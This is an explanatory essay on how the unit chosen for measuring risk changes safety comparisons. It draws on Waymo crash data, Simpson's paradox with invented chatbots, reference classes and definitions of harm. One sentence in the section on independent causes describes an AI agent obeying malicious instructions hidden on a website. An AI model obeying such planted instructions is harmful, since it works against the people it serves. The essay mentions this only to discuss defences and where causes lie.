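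Even the railways don't rely on their total alone. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), assesses five groups separately: passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers and others. ORR's *Common safety indicators* adds a sixth category, "whole society", for the combined risk. For the year to March 2025, ORR listed 22 trespasser deaths and 320 suicides or suspected suicides separately from other deaths. If it had added all the deaths together, a change in the number of suicides could have hidden a change in the number of passengers killed.

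### Waymo's injury crashes by type

Waymo divides its crashes by type as well as by severity. Overall, it had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark, but the reduction varies widely by crash type. The table compares its injury crashes of each type over the same 271.3 million miles with the number expected from the benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Observed | Reduction |
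|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up only 17% of the expected crashes in the table but 53% of the observed ones. Without them, the reduction would be 90%. (The types add up to slightly fewer crashes than Waymo's overall totals.)

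When a Waymo is in a rear-end crash, usually the other car has run into the back of it, so these crashes don't show that Waymos are bad at keeping their distance from the car in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash reports from all driverless-car companies with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two are equally common, because every rear-end crash between two of them has one driver in front and one behind.

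The driverless cars may still have contributed to some of these crashes, since a car that brakes too sharply is more likely to be hit. Jang looks for signs of this in whether the cars were stationary at impact and finds none, but that check is indirect. Waymo would need evidence about its braking to show that it could not have avoided more of the 88 crashes.

The split helps engineers see which type of crash to work on. It also helps a city judge whether Waymo's results would apply there, because a city with few intersections and many rear-end crashes would probably benefit less than the 82% suggests.

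### Koopman's objection to a net figure

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks reducing total harm is only the minimum that driverless cars should achieve. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that all American cars become driverless and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, killed by cars that were speeding and had just run red lights. He expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks it would be right to object, even though 30,000 fewer people die each year.

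Koopman calls a pattern like this a "risk hot spot". It may involve a vulnerable group, a broken traffic law or a specific design fault. He also worries about risk transfer, in which a new technology makes some people safer by endangering others. In another of his examples, wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples.

One reply is that analysts can give the deaths of vulnerable people more weight and still use a single total. Koopman's figures show how much would depend on that weight. If the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 tripled to 22,566 and all other deaths fell from 32,478 to zero, the unweighted total would fall by 44%.

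| Weight of a pedestrian's death | Weighted total before | Weighted total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 22,566 | −44% |
| 2 | 47,522 | 45,132 | −5% |
| 3 | 55,044 | 67,698 | +23% |

The change becomes harmful once a pedestrian's death counts for more than about 2.16 other deaths. Koopman objects to choosing any such number, because weights let one group's interests override another's. He prefers a set of minimum standards, following the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means choosing an option that is good enough on every requirement instead of the best on one. A driverless car would have to cause no more harm overall than human drivers, avoid shifting substantial risk to any identifiable group, obey traffic laws unless it had a good reason not to, and meet several other conditions. Doing very well on one standard could not make up for failing another.

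Supporters of a net figure can answer that strict standards also cause deaths. If society refused the imaginary cars for the two years engineers needed to fix the problem near schools, 60,000 more people would die than if it had accepted them. Those people matter as much as the children, even though nobody could name them. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

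Koopman agrees that saving lives is good and that cars need not be perfect. He disagrees with supporters of a net figure in that he would accept saving somewhat fewer lives at first in order to meet the other conditions. His standards still involve some weighting. He rules out a "substantive" increase in risk to a group such as pedestrians, and whoever decides what counts as substantive is deciding how much harm to that group society should accept in return for saving other lives.

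Koopman's case in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* rests partly on a prediction that people will judge each crash by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves. He gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove off with the person trapped underneath. Few people would forgive a human driver for that, or excuse the company because its crash rate was low. Such reactions are a good reason for companies to publish more than a total, but they don't show that using the total to decide whether to allow the cars would lead to the wrong decision.

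Waymo's record so far shows no transfer of risk to the groups it reports. Its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each at least 82% below the human benchmark. Waymo can answer Koopman this way only because it publishes separate figures, and those figures don't cover all of Koopman's concerns. For example, they don't separate children from other pedestrians, and injury counts leave out a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

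### Safer in each type but worse overall

A total can also rank two systems in the wrong order when they do different work. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations, some routine and some with users in crisis.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in routine conversations | 90 in 900,000 (0.10 per 1,000) | 40 in 500,000 (0.08 per 1,000) |
| Harms in crisis conversations | 400 in 100,000 (4.0 per 1,000) | 1,500 in 500,000 (3.0 per 1,000) |
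| All harms | 490 in 1,000,000 (0.49 per 1,000) | 1,540 in 1,000,000 (1.54 per 1,000) |

B has a lower rate in both types of conversation, but its overall rate is more than three times A's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because crisis conversations are far more dangerous with either chatbot, and they make up half of B's conversations but only a tenth of A's.

An analyst can correct for this by applying each chatbot's crisis and non-crisis rates to the same mix of conversations. If 10% of B's conversations had been crises, as with A, its overall rate would have been 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.37 per 1,000, lower than A's 0.49. If half of A's conversations had been crises, as with B, its rate would have been 2.05 per 1,000, higher than B's 1.54. Waymo makes a similar correction when it adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive.

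Whether to make the correction depends on why the mix differs. If people in distress choose B because it helps them, the overall rate unfairly makes B look worse for attracting them. But if B's replies turn routine conversations into crises, those crises are part of the harm it does, and comparing only within each type would hide that harm. Either way, a health service that has to treat the people harmed needs to know about all 1,540 cases.

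Jang's crash data have a milder version of the same problem. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. But about half of the driverless cars were empty. When someone was inside, 44% of driverless crashes caused an injury, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang warns that trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. The 44% is a fairer measure of how well the cars protect people in a crash, though the 28% includes a real benefit, since an empty car has nobody inside to injure.

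### Splitting a risk to pass a limit

Separate figures also create a problem if a regulator sets a limit for each type of harm, because a company can meet the limit by splitting one type into several. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 users a year, and a medical chatbot fails because it has a 3 in 10,000 chance of giving a user a dangerous dose. The company then divides dangerous doses into five types, such as painkillers, sedatives, antibiotics, heart drugs and insulin, each with an equal share of the risk. Each type now has a risk of 0.6 in 10,000, so the chatbot passes even though users are in as much danger as before.

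Something similar could happen under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. Analysts list hazardous events and rate each one on three scales, which are the severity of the possible injury, the car's exposure to the situation, and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that fail on a dark, winding country road, and explains that one way to rate exposure is by how often the driving situation arises. According to EE World, an event with the highest rating on all three scales requires the strictest safety measures.

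An analyst could replace "driving on a dark, winding road" with separate entries for the same road in rain, fog, snow and dry weather. Each situation is less common than the original, so each could get a lower exposure rating and lead to weaker requirements, even though the headlights would be just as likely to fail on a dark road and a failure would be just as dangerous.

Johansson and Sanfridson, two engineers in the car industry, argue that the standard's method doesn't directly suit automated driving, partly because the number of relevant driving situations may be vast. They propose grouping outcomes by consequence instead and limiting how often each class may occur. All fatal crashes would count towards the same limit, whatever the weather, so a company would gain nothing by dividing driving situations more finely. It could still try to move harms into a less serious class, though deaths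 are harder to reclassify than driving situations.

A chatbot regulator could get the same protection by setting one limit for all dangerous doses. If it also wanted limits for individual types, it could split that limit among them. With a total limit of 1 in 10,000, five types would get 0.2 in 10,000 each and ten types would get 0.1, so listing more types would never allow more harm in total.

### Too few events in each group

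Honest analysts can also split the data too far. Waymo's table has nine types of injury crash, and the company operates in five areas. Dividing the 167 observed crashes by both type and area would create 45 groups with an average of fewer than 4 crashes each. If human drivers would be expected to have 4 crashes in one of these groups, Waymos that were equally dangerous would still have 8 or more about 5% of the time, and an analyst might report that Waymos had doubled the risk.

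Waymo's airbag figures show that similar percentage reductions can warrant very different levels of confidence. There were 34 front-to-rear crashes in which any airbag deployed, against an expected 57, a reduction of about 41% that Waymo treats as statistically significant. Secondary crashes numbered 19 against an expected 30, a 37% reduction that Waymo does not treat as significant. Head-on crashes numbered 9 against an expected 13. A count of 9 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 4 to 17, so Waymos could be better or worse than human drivers at avoiding these crashes.

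Splitting serious-injury crashes by city gives even smaller counts. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles. The table shows the expected number of crashes in each city, estimated from Waymo's mileage and its rounded human benchmark for that city.

| City | Expected serious-injury crashes | Observed | Chance of none if Waymos were as dangerous as human drivers |
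|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Earlier comparisons had even less data. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes several studies, each based on fewer than 20 crashes, that reached conflicting conclusions about whether automated cars were safer than human drivers. A later study by Banerjee and colleagues used 42 crashes from California and concluded that the cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse per mile. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concludes that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the two least severe of its four classes of event. Splitting that record by crash type would have left too little data to detect such differences even in those two classes.

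Small groups also produce false findings when an analyst tests many of them. With a 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. For 45 independent groups, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.1% for each of the 45 groups. At that threshold, a group with no crashes counts as an improvement only if at least about 7 were expected. Most of the groups would probably have too few crashes to reveal a real change.

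A larger sample doesn't correct for badly sorted crashes. Jang first limited the data to crashes that caused a significant injury, set off an airbag or required a tow. By this definition, the share of backing crashes seemed to be 10.3 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. But companies often tow a driverless car with little damage because it can't resume driving by itself. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained. The share of sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.

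Jang therefore claims a difference only if it appears under every definition he tried. Two differences did. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes rather than rates per mile, so they can't show which cars crash less often.

Someone looking for Koopman's hot spots has to look at small groups, because children in school zones will always be a small part of the data. But if the number of injuries in such a group looks high, the company can run one test, instead of 45, on the next year's crashes, which played no part in raising the suspicion. If the pattern suggests a specific fault, such as failing to stop for school buses, engineers can also look for that fault in the cars' driving records without waiting for more children to be hurt.

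## Whether any unit can be justified

Analysts can change which of two AI systems looks safer by changing what they count, what they divide by, or how heavily they weigh a bruise against a death. A sceptic could conclude that no unit of risk is better than any other. The argument has four steps:

1. Analysts can measure the same harm in many units.
2. Different units can rank the same systems in different orders.
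3. No fact shows that one unit is the right one.
4. The choice of unit therefore expresses the values or interests of whoever makes it.

*The Risk Game* (Slovic, 1997) lists nine ways to express the deaths from a hazard such as a toxic chemical. They include deaths per million people, per million people living within a certain distance of the hazard, per facility, per ton of chemical produced, and per million dollars of product, as well as lost life expectancy. Rankings change with the unit, as the earlier figures for coal mining and for chatbots and self-harm showed.

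Better statistics can't settle which unit to use. Measuring lost life expectancy gives a child's death more weight than a pensioner's, while counting deaths weights them equally, which Slovic points out is also a value judgement. Fischhoff's *Risk*, a guide to public controversies about hazards, adds that a yearly average treats a technology that kills a few people every year the same as one that is usually harmless but occasionally causes a catastrophe.

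Choosing a unit involves people's interests because some gain from the choice and others lose. Fischhoff warns that a definition of risk can affect policy debates, safety spending and the distribution of political power, even when analysts adopt it only because their discipline always has. Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power" because he thinks whoever controls the definition controls which option looks best.

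### The reference class problem

The reference class problem in philosophy gives a more general reason to doubt that facts alone can determine the right rate. Any event belongs to many groups, and its probability depends on which group the analyst uses.

Suppose one of the invented chatbot's users is a 16-year-old who tells it about suicidal thoughts. She belongs to all four groups in this table.

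| Group | Users | Injured in the month | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 200,000 | 4 | 20 per million |
| Teenagers | 20,000 | 1 | 50 per million |
| Users who mention suicidal thoughts | 300 | 2 | About 6,700 per million |
| Teenagers who mention suicidal thoughts | 30 | 0 | None observed |

Her risk looks more than 300 times higher if the analyst groups her with users who mention suicidal thoughts than with all users. The last group resembles her most, but it is so small that, even with no recorded events, its true rate could be as high as about 10% by the zero-event formula.

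In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects most theories of probability, including many that don't define probability as a frequency. He suggests that every probability is relative to some condition, so "how likely is she to be injured?" is incomplete until someone names the group. Each row of the table then answers a different question. But Hájek accepts that we still need to know which answer to act on.

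This is harder for her parents than for a regulator. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem when analysts make predictions about many people at once, but can't solve it for one individual. Doctors face the same difficulty as the parents with every patient. Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the real problem in judging one person's chances is deciding which considerations to use.

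### Loss of welfare

One reply to the sceptic is that harms matter only because of how they affect people's lives. A misread traffic light, for example, is bad because someone may end up worse off. On this view the right unit is loss of welfare, and every other unit is a better or worse substitute for it. Injuries per user may be a decent substitute, but injuries per million dollars of revenue is a poor one because a company could lower that rate by raising its prices.

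To measure a loss, an analyst has to say what the person is worse off than. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of welfare for this. If an action caused the outcome, its harm is:

harm = (the default or the result of an alternative action, whichever is lower) − the actual result

The harm is zero if this is negative. If there are several alternatives, Beckers and colleagues use the one that gives the largest harm.

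The choice of default can change which option looks more harmful. In one of their examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable at 0.5 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Surgery usually cures the patient but is sometimes fatal. Suppose it kills 2% of patients. If the default is full health, the medicine does far more harm, about 0.5 per patient against at most 0.02 for surgery. If the default is 0.5, which might suit a patient who is used to the medicine, the medicine does no harm and surgery does 0.01 per patient.

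The default also determines whether a chatbot's omissions count as harm. Suppose a person in crisis has a welfare of 0.4, a chatbot gives a useless reply that leaves her there, and a competent reply would have raised her to 0.7. The chatbot's reply did no harm if the default is her welfare without a chatbot, but it did 0.3 of harm if the default is what a competent reply would have achieved. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, so using the first default could remove most of the harm from a record.

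People who agree that harm is a loss compared with some alternative can still disagree about how much harm occurred. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson propose a rival definition, which compares an action only with a default action such as giving no treatment. Beckers and colleagues apply both definitions to two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

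| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60% and does nothing for 40%, half of whom die | Cures 80% and kills 20% |
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 16% | 20% |

By Richens and colleagues' definition, Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues count all 20% as harmed because the treatment killed them, even if the disease would have killed them later. Treatment 1 harms 16% because 80% of the patients who die after it would have survived with Treatment 2.

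Both definitions explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1, which a count of deaths cannot do. But a regulator that banned treatments harming more than 15% of patients would allow both treatments under one definition and ban both under the other. *Counterfactual harm* objects that Beckers and colleagues' definition labels some harmless actions as harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who withholds treatment from every patient counts as harming none of them.

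Adding up the losses requires further choices. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do the same harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms only members of a poor minority, and the other harms people who are effectively chosen at random. Most people would object more to the first. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when a group suffers disproportionately, but the analyst has to decide which groups to protect, how large a gap triggers the penalty and how large the penalty is. The analyst also needs a probability for each loss. *Objective Consequentialism and the Plurality of Chances* (Wroński, 2020) points out that one outcome can have several chances at once, so a theory that judges acts by their likely results has to specify which chance to use.

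Some losses may also be impossible to measure. Fischhoff notes that worry about a hazard harms people even if the accident never happens. The stress, spread over a large population, could outweigh the technology's benefits and still be too diffuse for researchers to detect. Many people also reject the idea that only welfare matters. They would say that a company wrongs a user if it secretly reads her conversations, even if she never finds out or suffers any loss.

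### What the decision depends on

An analyst can avoid measuring welfare directly by starting from the decision that the figure should inform. Suppose an engineer has time to fix one of two flaws. She needs to know how many injuries each fix would prevent, but not the injury rate per user, because neither fix changes the number of users. Once we know her options and aim, which unit she needs is largely a question of fact.

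This is a strong reply to the claim that no fact favours one unit over another, but someone still has to choose the decision and the options. The US National Academies criticise 1970s comparisons of coal and nuclear power for ignoring the option of slowing growth in energy demand. A regulator comparing two chatbots could make the same mistake. Injuries per conversation is a sensible unit if the regulator is only choosing which chatbot people should use for a fixed number of conversations, but if it could also limit how long people spend talking to chatbots, it needs to know the harm per user as well.

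People's preferences can also change with how the figures are presented. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the chances of surviving (for example, 68% of surgery patients live for at least a year), while others saw the same facts as chances of dying (32% die within a year). The share who chose radiation rose from 18% to 44% when the figures described deaths, and the effect was as strong for doctors as for everyone else. An analyst who asks which figure would change a person's decision may therefore find that a change in wording is enough, even when the facts are the same.

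A developer that publishes one rate for everyone has a more practical problem. Its readers face different decisions, so its choice of unit determines which of them the rate serves.

### Independent causes

A hundred injuries could come from one faulty update or from 100 separate flaws. Which of these happened doesn't depend on anyone's values, and it affects how far to trust the rate. Someone could therefore argue that the right unit is the independent cause, such as the faulty update.

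But a count of causes doesn't show how much harm occurred. An update that injures one person would count the same as an update that injures 10,000.

Most failures also have causes at several levels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an AI agent's failures into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and treats them as complementary views of the same failure. Suppose an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden on a website. Its developer could have filtered the agent's inputs better, and the company using it could have blocked websites known to contain malicious text. Each would be right to focus on the cause it can control, so the choice of level depends on who is deciding.

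Science can narrow the choice of level without settling it. The National Academies ask whether a regulator should assess a narrow class of pollutants such as dioxins or a broad class of thousands of chlorine compounds. Toxicologists can say which compounds act in similar ways, but someone still has to judge how similar they must be to count as one risk.

Causes may also be harder to classify than harms. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, coders agreed slightly more on the type of harm (agreement score 0.73) than on the failure mode (0.67), which goes against the hope that causes would provide a more objective unit.

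### A rule fixed in advance

If several units are defensible, people could agree on one before anyone sees the results. A country benefits from choosing one side of the road to drive on, even though neither side is better. A fixed unit allows comparisons between years and companies, and a company can't switch units after discovering which makes it look best. Sidhu and colleagues note that agreed definitions standardise which events people recognise as AI incidents.

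Allmendinger and colleagues published rules of this kind for their 1,901 incidents. They record where each harm first arose, and allow one answer per incident:

- "Capability" covers harm from the system's own outputs or behaviour, such as a wrong output that harms the person it concerns.
- "Human interaction" covers harm that arises where people use or meet the system, such as deception or over-reliance.
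- "Systemic" covers harm to wider systems such as markets or institutions, when the harm exists only in aggregate.

Another researcher could check the count by applying the same rules, but the rules also affect what the count measures. If a chatbot's false medical advice injures a patient and the publicity then damages trust in hospitals, the incident counts only as "capability", because the injury came first. The number of systemic incidents would understate how often AI harms institutions, though a reader who knows the rule can allow for this.

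A rule published early can still be a bad one. An industry could agree to report deaths per million dollars of revenue and do so for decades. A developer may also know its product well enough to predict which unit will make it look safer. Slovic proposes letting the people affected help write the rules. He compares defining risk to a game, since different games need different rules and the players have to agree on them. Public participation would make it harder for a company to choose a unit purely in its own interest, though the participants could still agree on a misleading one.

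### Conclusions that hold under every unit

An analyst can also avoid choosing a unit by accepting a conclusion only if it holds under every reasonable one. The sceptic's argument depends on different units leading to different conclusions, so it doesn't apply to a conclusion that passes this test. Waymo's injury record comes close to passing. Its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark in every crash category Waymo reports, and they would still have had fewer per passenger mile under the invented occupancy figures. Its record on deaths is still too short to pass the test.

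This approach suits people who object to a single total. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* notes that some people want to consider different deaths and injuries separately, for example because they think certain individuals deserve special protection. Another reason, given by Fischhoff, is that a definition of risk that covers only one kind of harm favours technologies that do several kinds. If only injuries counted, a chatbot that causes 10 injuries, 10 frauds and 10 privacy breaches would look better than one that causes 20 injuries and nothing else.

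Some AI incident data already record different kinds of harm separately. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, each with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harms. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so every incident has 30 ratings.

With that many measures, systems will rarely come out in the same order on all of them. Suppose two chatbots are equally likely to do better on each of ten kinds of harm, and the results are independent. The chance that one of them does better on all ten is:

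2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%

With three kinds of harm, the chance of complete agreement would be 25%. Real measures overlap, so they agree more often than this, but adding a measure can never make complete agreement more likely. A developer could exploit this by adding a measure on which its chatbot does well, which would block any conclusion that the chatbot is worse. Someone therefore has to decide which units are reasonable, and the sceptic can ask what justifies that decision.

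Analysts may also have to withhold a verdict in many cases. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, decline to give an estimate if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat that as a finding. But a regulator still has to allow or restrict the chatbot, even without a verdict.

### One chatbot's record and three readers

The invented chatbot's users again double their conversations while injuries per conversation fall, but this time its developer also removes one of the three failure modes. Both columns below show long-run monthly averages, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

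| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 200,000 | None |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| People injured | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| Injuries per million conversations | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| Injuries per million users | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Failure modes | 3 | 2 | −33% |

One of the two remaining failure modes causes five of the six injuries. A regulator is deciding whether to restrict the chatbot, an engineer what to fix, and a user whether to keep using it. The table shows what each person would look at under the five approaches.

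| Approach | Regulator | Engineer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of welfare | Total loss to everyone affected, including non-users | Loss from each failure mode | Her own expected loss |
| What the decision depends on | Harm that a restriction would prevent, minus harm from losing the chatbot | Injuries that each fix would prevent | Her chance of injury, given how she uses it |
| Independent causes | 2 failure modes | 2 failure modes | 2 failure modes |
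| A rule fixed in advance | The rate named in the law | One definition of an unsafe reply for all versions | The same published rate for every chatbot |
| Every reasonable unit | No verdict on whether the chatbot became safer | A fix that helps on every measure | A switch only to a chatbot that is better on every measure |

The engineer has the easiest task. She should probably start with the flaw that causes five injuries, whether she cares about welfare or about the number of injuries each fix prevents. Counting causes helps her find the flaws, but it gives users almost no idea of their own risk.

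The regulator's verdict could depend on whether the law specifies injuries per conversation, by which the chatbot improved, or injuries per user, by which it got worse. Setting the unit in advance would stop the developer from choosing one afterwards, but whoever wrote the law would still have to choose it.

Whether the user's risk has risen depends on her own habits. If her risk is proportional to her number of conversations and she still has five a month, it has fallen from 20 to 15 per million, even though the average for all users went up. If she now has ten, it has risen to 30 per million. These figures could be badly wrong for her if she belongs to a group at much higher risk, as the 16-year-old does.

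### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues, whose criticism of disengagement rankings came up earlier, propose dealing with mismatches between data and claims through an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. They want evaluators to start with the claim or decision and then work out what evidence it needs, rather than start with whatever data they have. A contract has five requirements, which the right-hand column applies to an invented claim that a chatbot's average user was less likely to be injured this year than last year.

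| Requirement | What the developer would have to write |
|---|---|
| Measure an outcome that represents what the claim is about | Injuries, unless there is evidence that unsafe replies track them |
| Specify the exposure | Users over a full year, because the claim is about users |
| Define where the claim applies | The countries, age groups and versions covered |
| Document how the data came about | How injuries reached the record, and how many probably did not |
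| Specify access, comparisons and independence | Who held the data, who chose the comparison, and who could check the result |

The contract would stop a developer from supporting this claim with a fall in injuries per conversation. Lin and colleagues also want developers to plan evaluations before deployment, because some information about use and failures can't be recovered later. For example, a company that never recorded how many people used its chatbot can't calculate a rate per user.

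This answers part of the sceptic's argument. Once someone states a claim, outsiders can check which units support it. But the contract doesn't determine which claim to make. From the record above, a developer could write a valid contract for "injuries per conversation fell by 25%", and a critic could write another for "injuries per user rose by 50%". Both would disclose their choices, but neither would have to explain why their claim matters more. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the claim and requiring every developer to address it, though it would then need to defend that choice.

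Lin and colleagues describe the contract as conceptual and don't present it as a new metric. They developed it from the case of driverless cars and say further research needs to establish how well it transfers to other kinds of AI. Chatbots will probably be a hard test, because their developers often can't observe injuries.

### A unit can be justified without being unique

There can be reasons to choose one unit over another, although the sceptic is right that no unit is uniquely correct. The same is true of map projections. No flat map can show both the shapes and the sizes of countries accurately. The Mercator projection keeps angles correct, which helps sailors, but it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, which is actually about 14 times larger. Using Mercator to compare the sizes of countries is therefore a mistake, even though there is no single correct projection.

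Some units of risk can be rejected for reasons that people with very different values can accept. For example, a hospital's AI system can lower its harm per output just by recalculating its risk scores more often, without making patients any safer. That is a reason to reject harm per output as a measure of patient safety.

Other choices do depend on values. A regulator that looks at total injuries prioritises the overall burden on society, while one that looks at injuries per user prioritises the risk to each person. Neither is making a factual error. But the sceptic groups values with interests, and the two are easier to separate than this implies. A regulator can explain to the public why it cares about the overall burden and keep using the same unit when the result is inconvenient, whereas a company that reports injuries per conversation only because that rate fell would drop the unit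 if the rate rose.

Exact cut-offs are still partly arbitrary. Britain's railways give extra weight to an injury that keeps a worker from normal duties for more than seven days. Nobody could show that seven is better than six or eight, though it is clearly better than 300, which would exclude nearly every injury. An analyst can check whether the exact choice matters by recalculating the results with six days and with eight. If the order of two systems changes when the cut-off moves by a day, the analyst should report that they are too close to rank.
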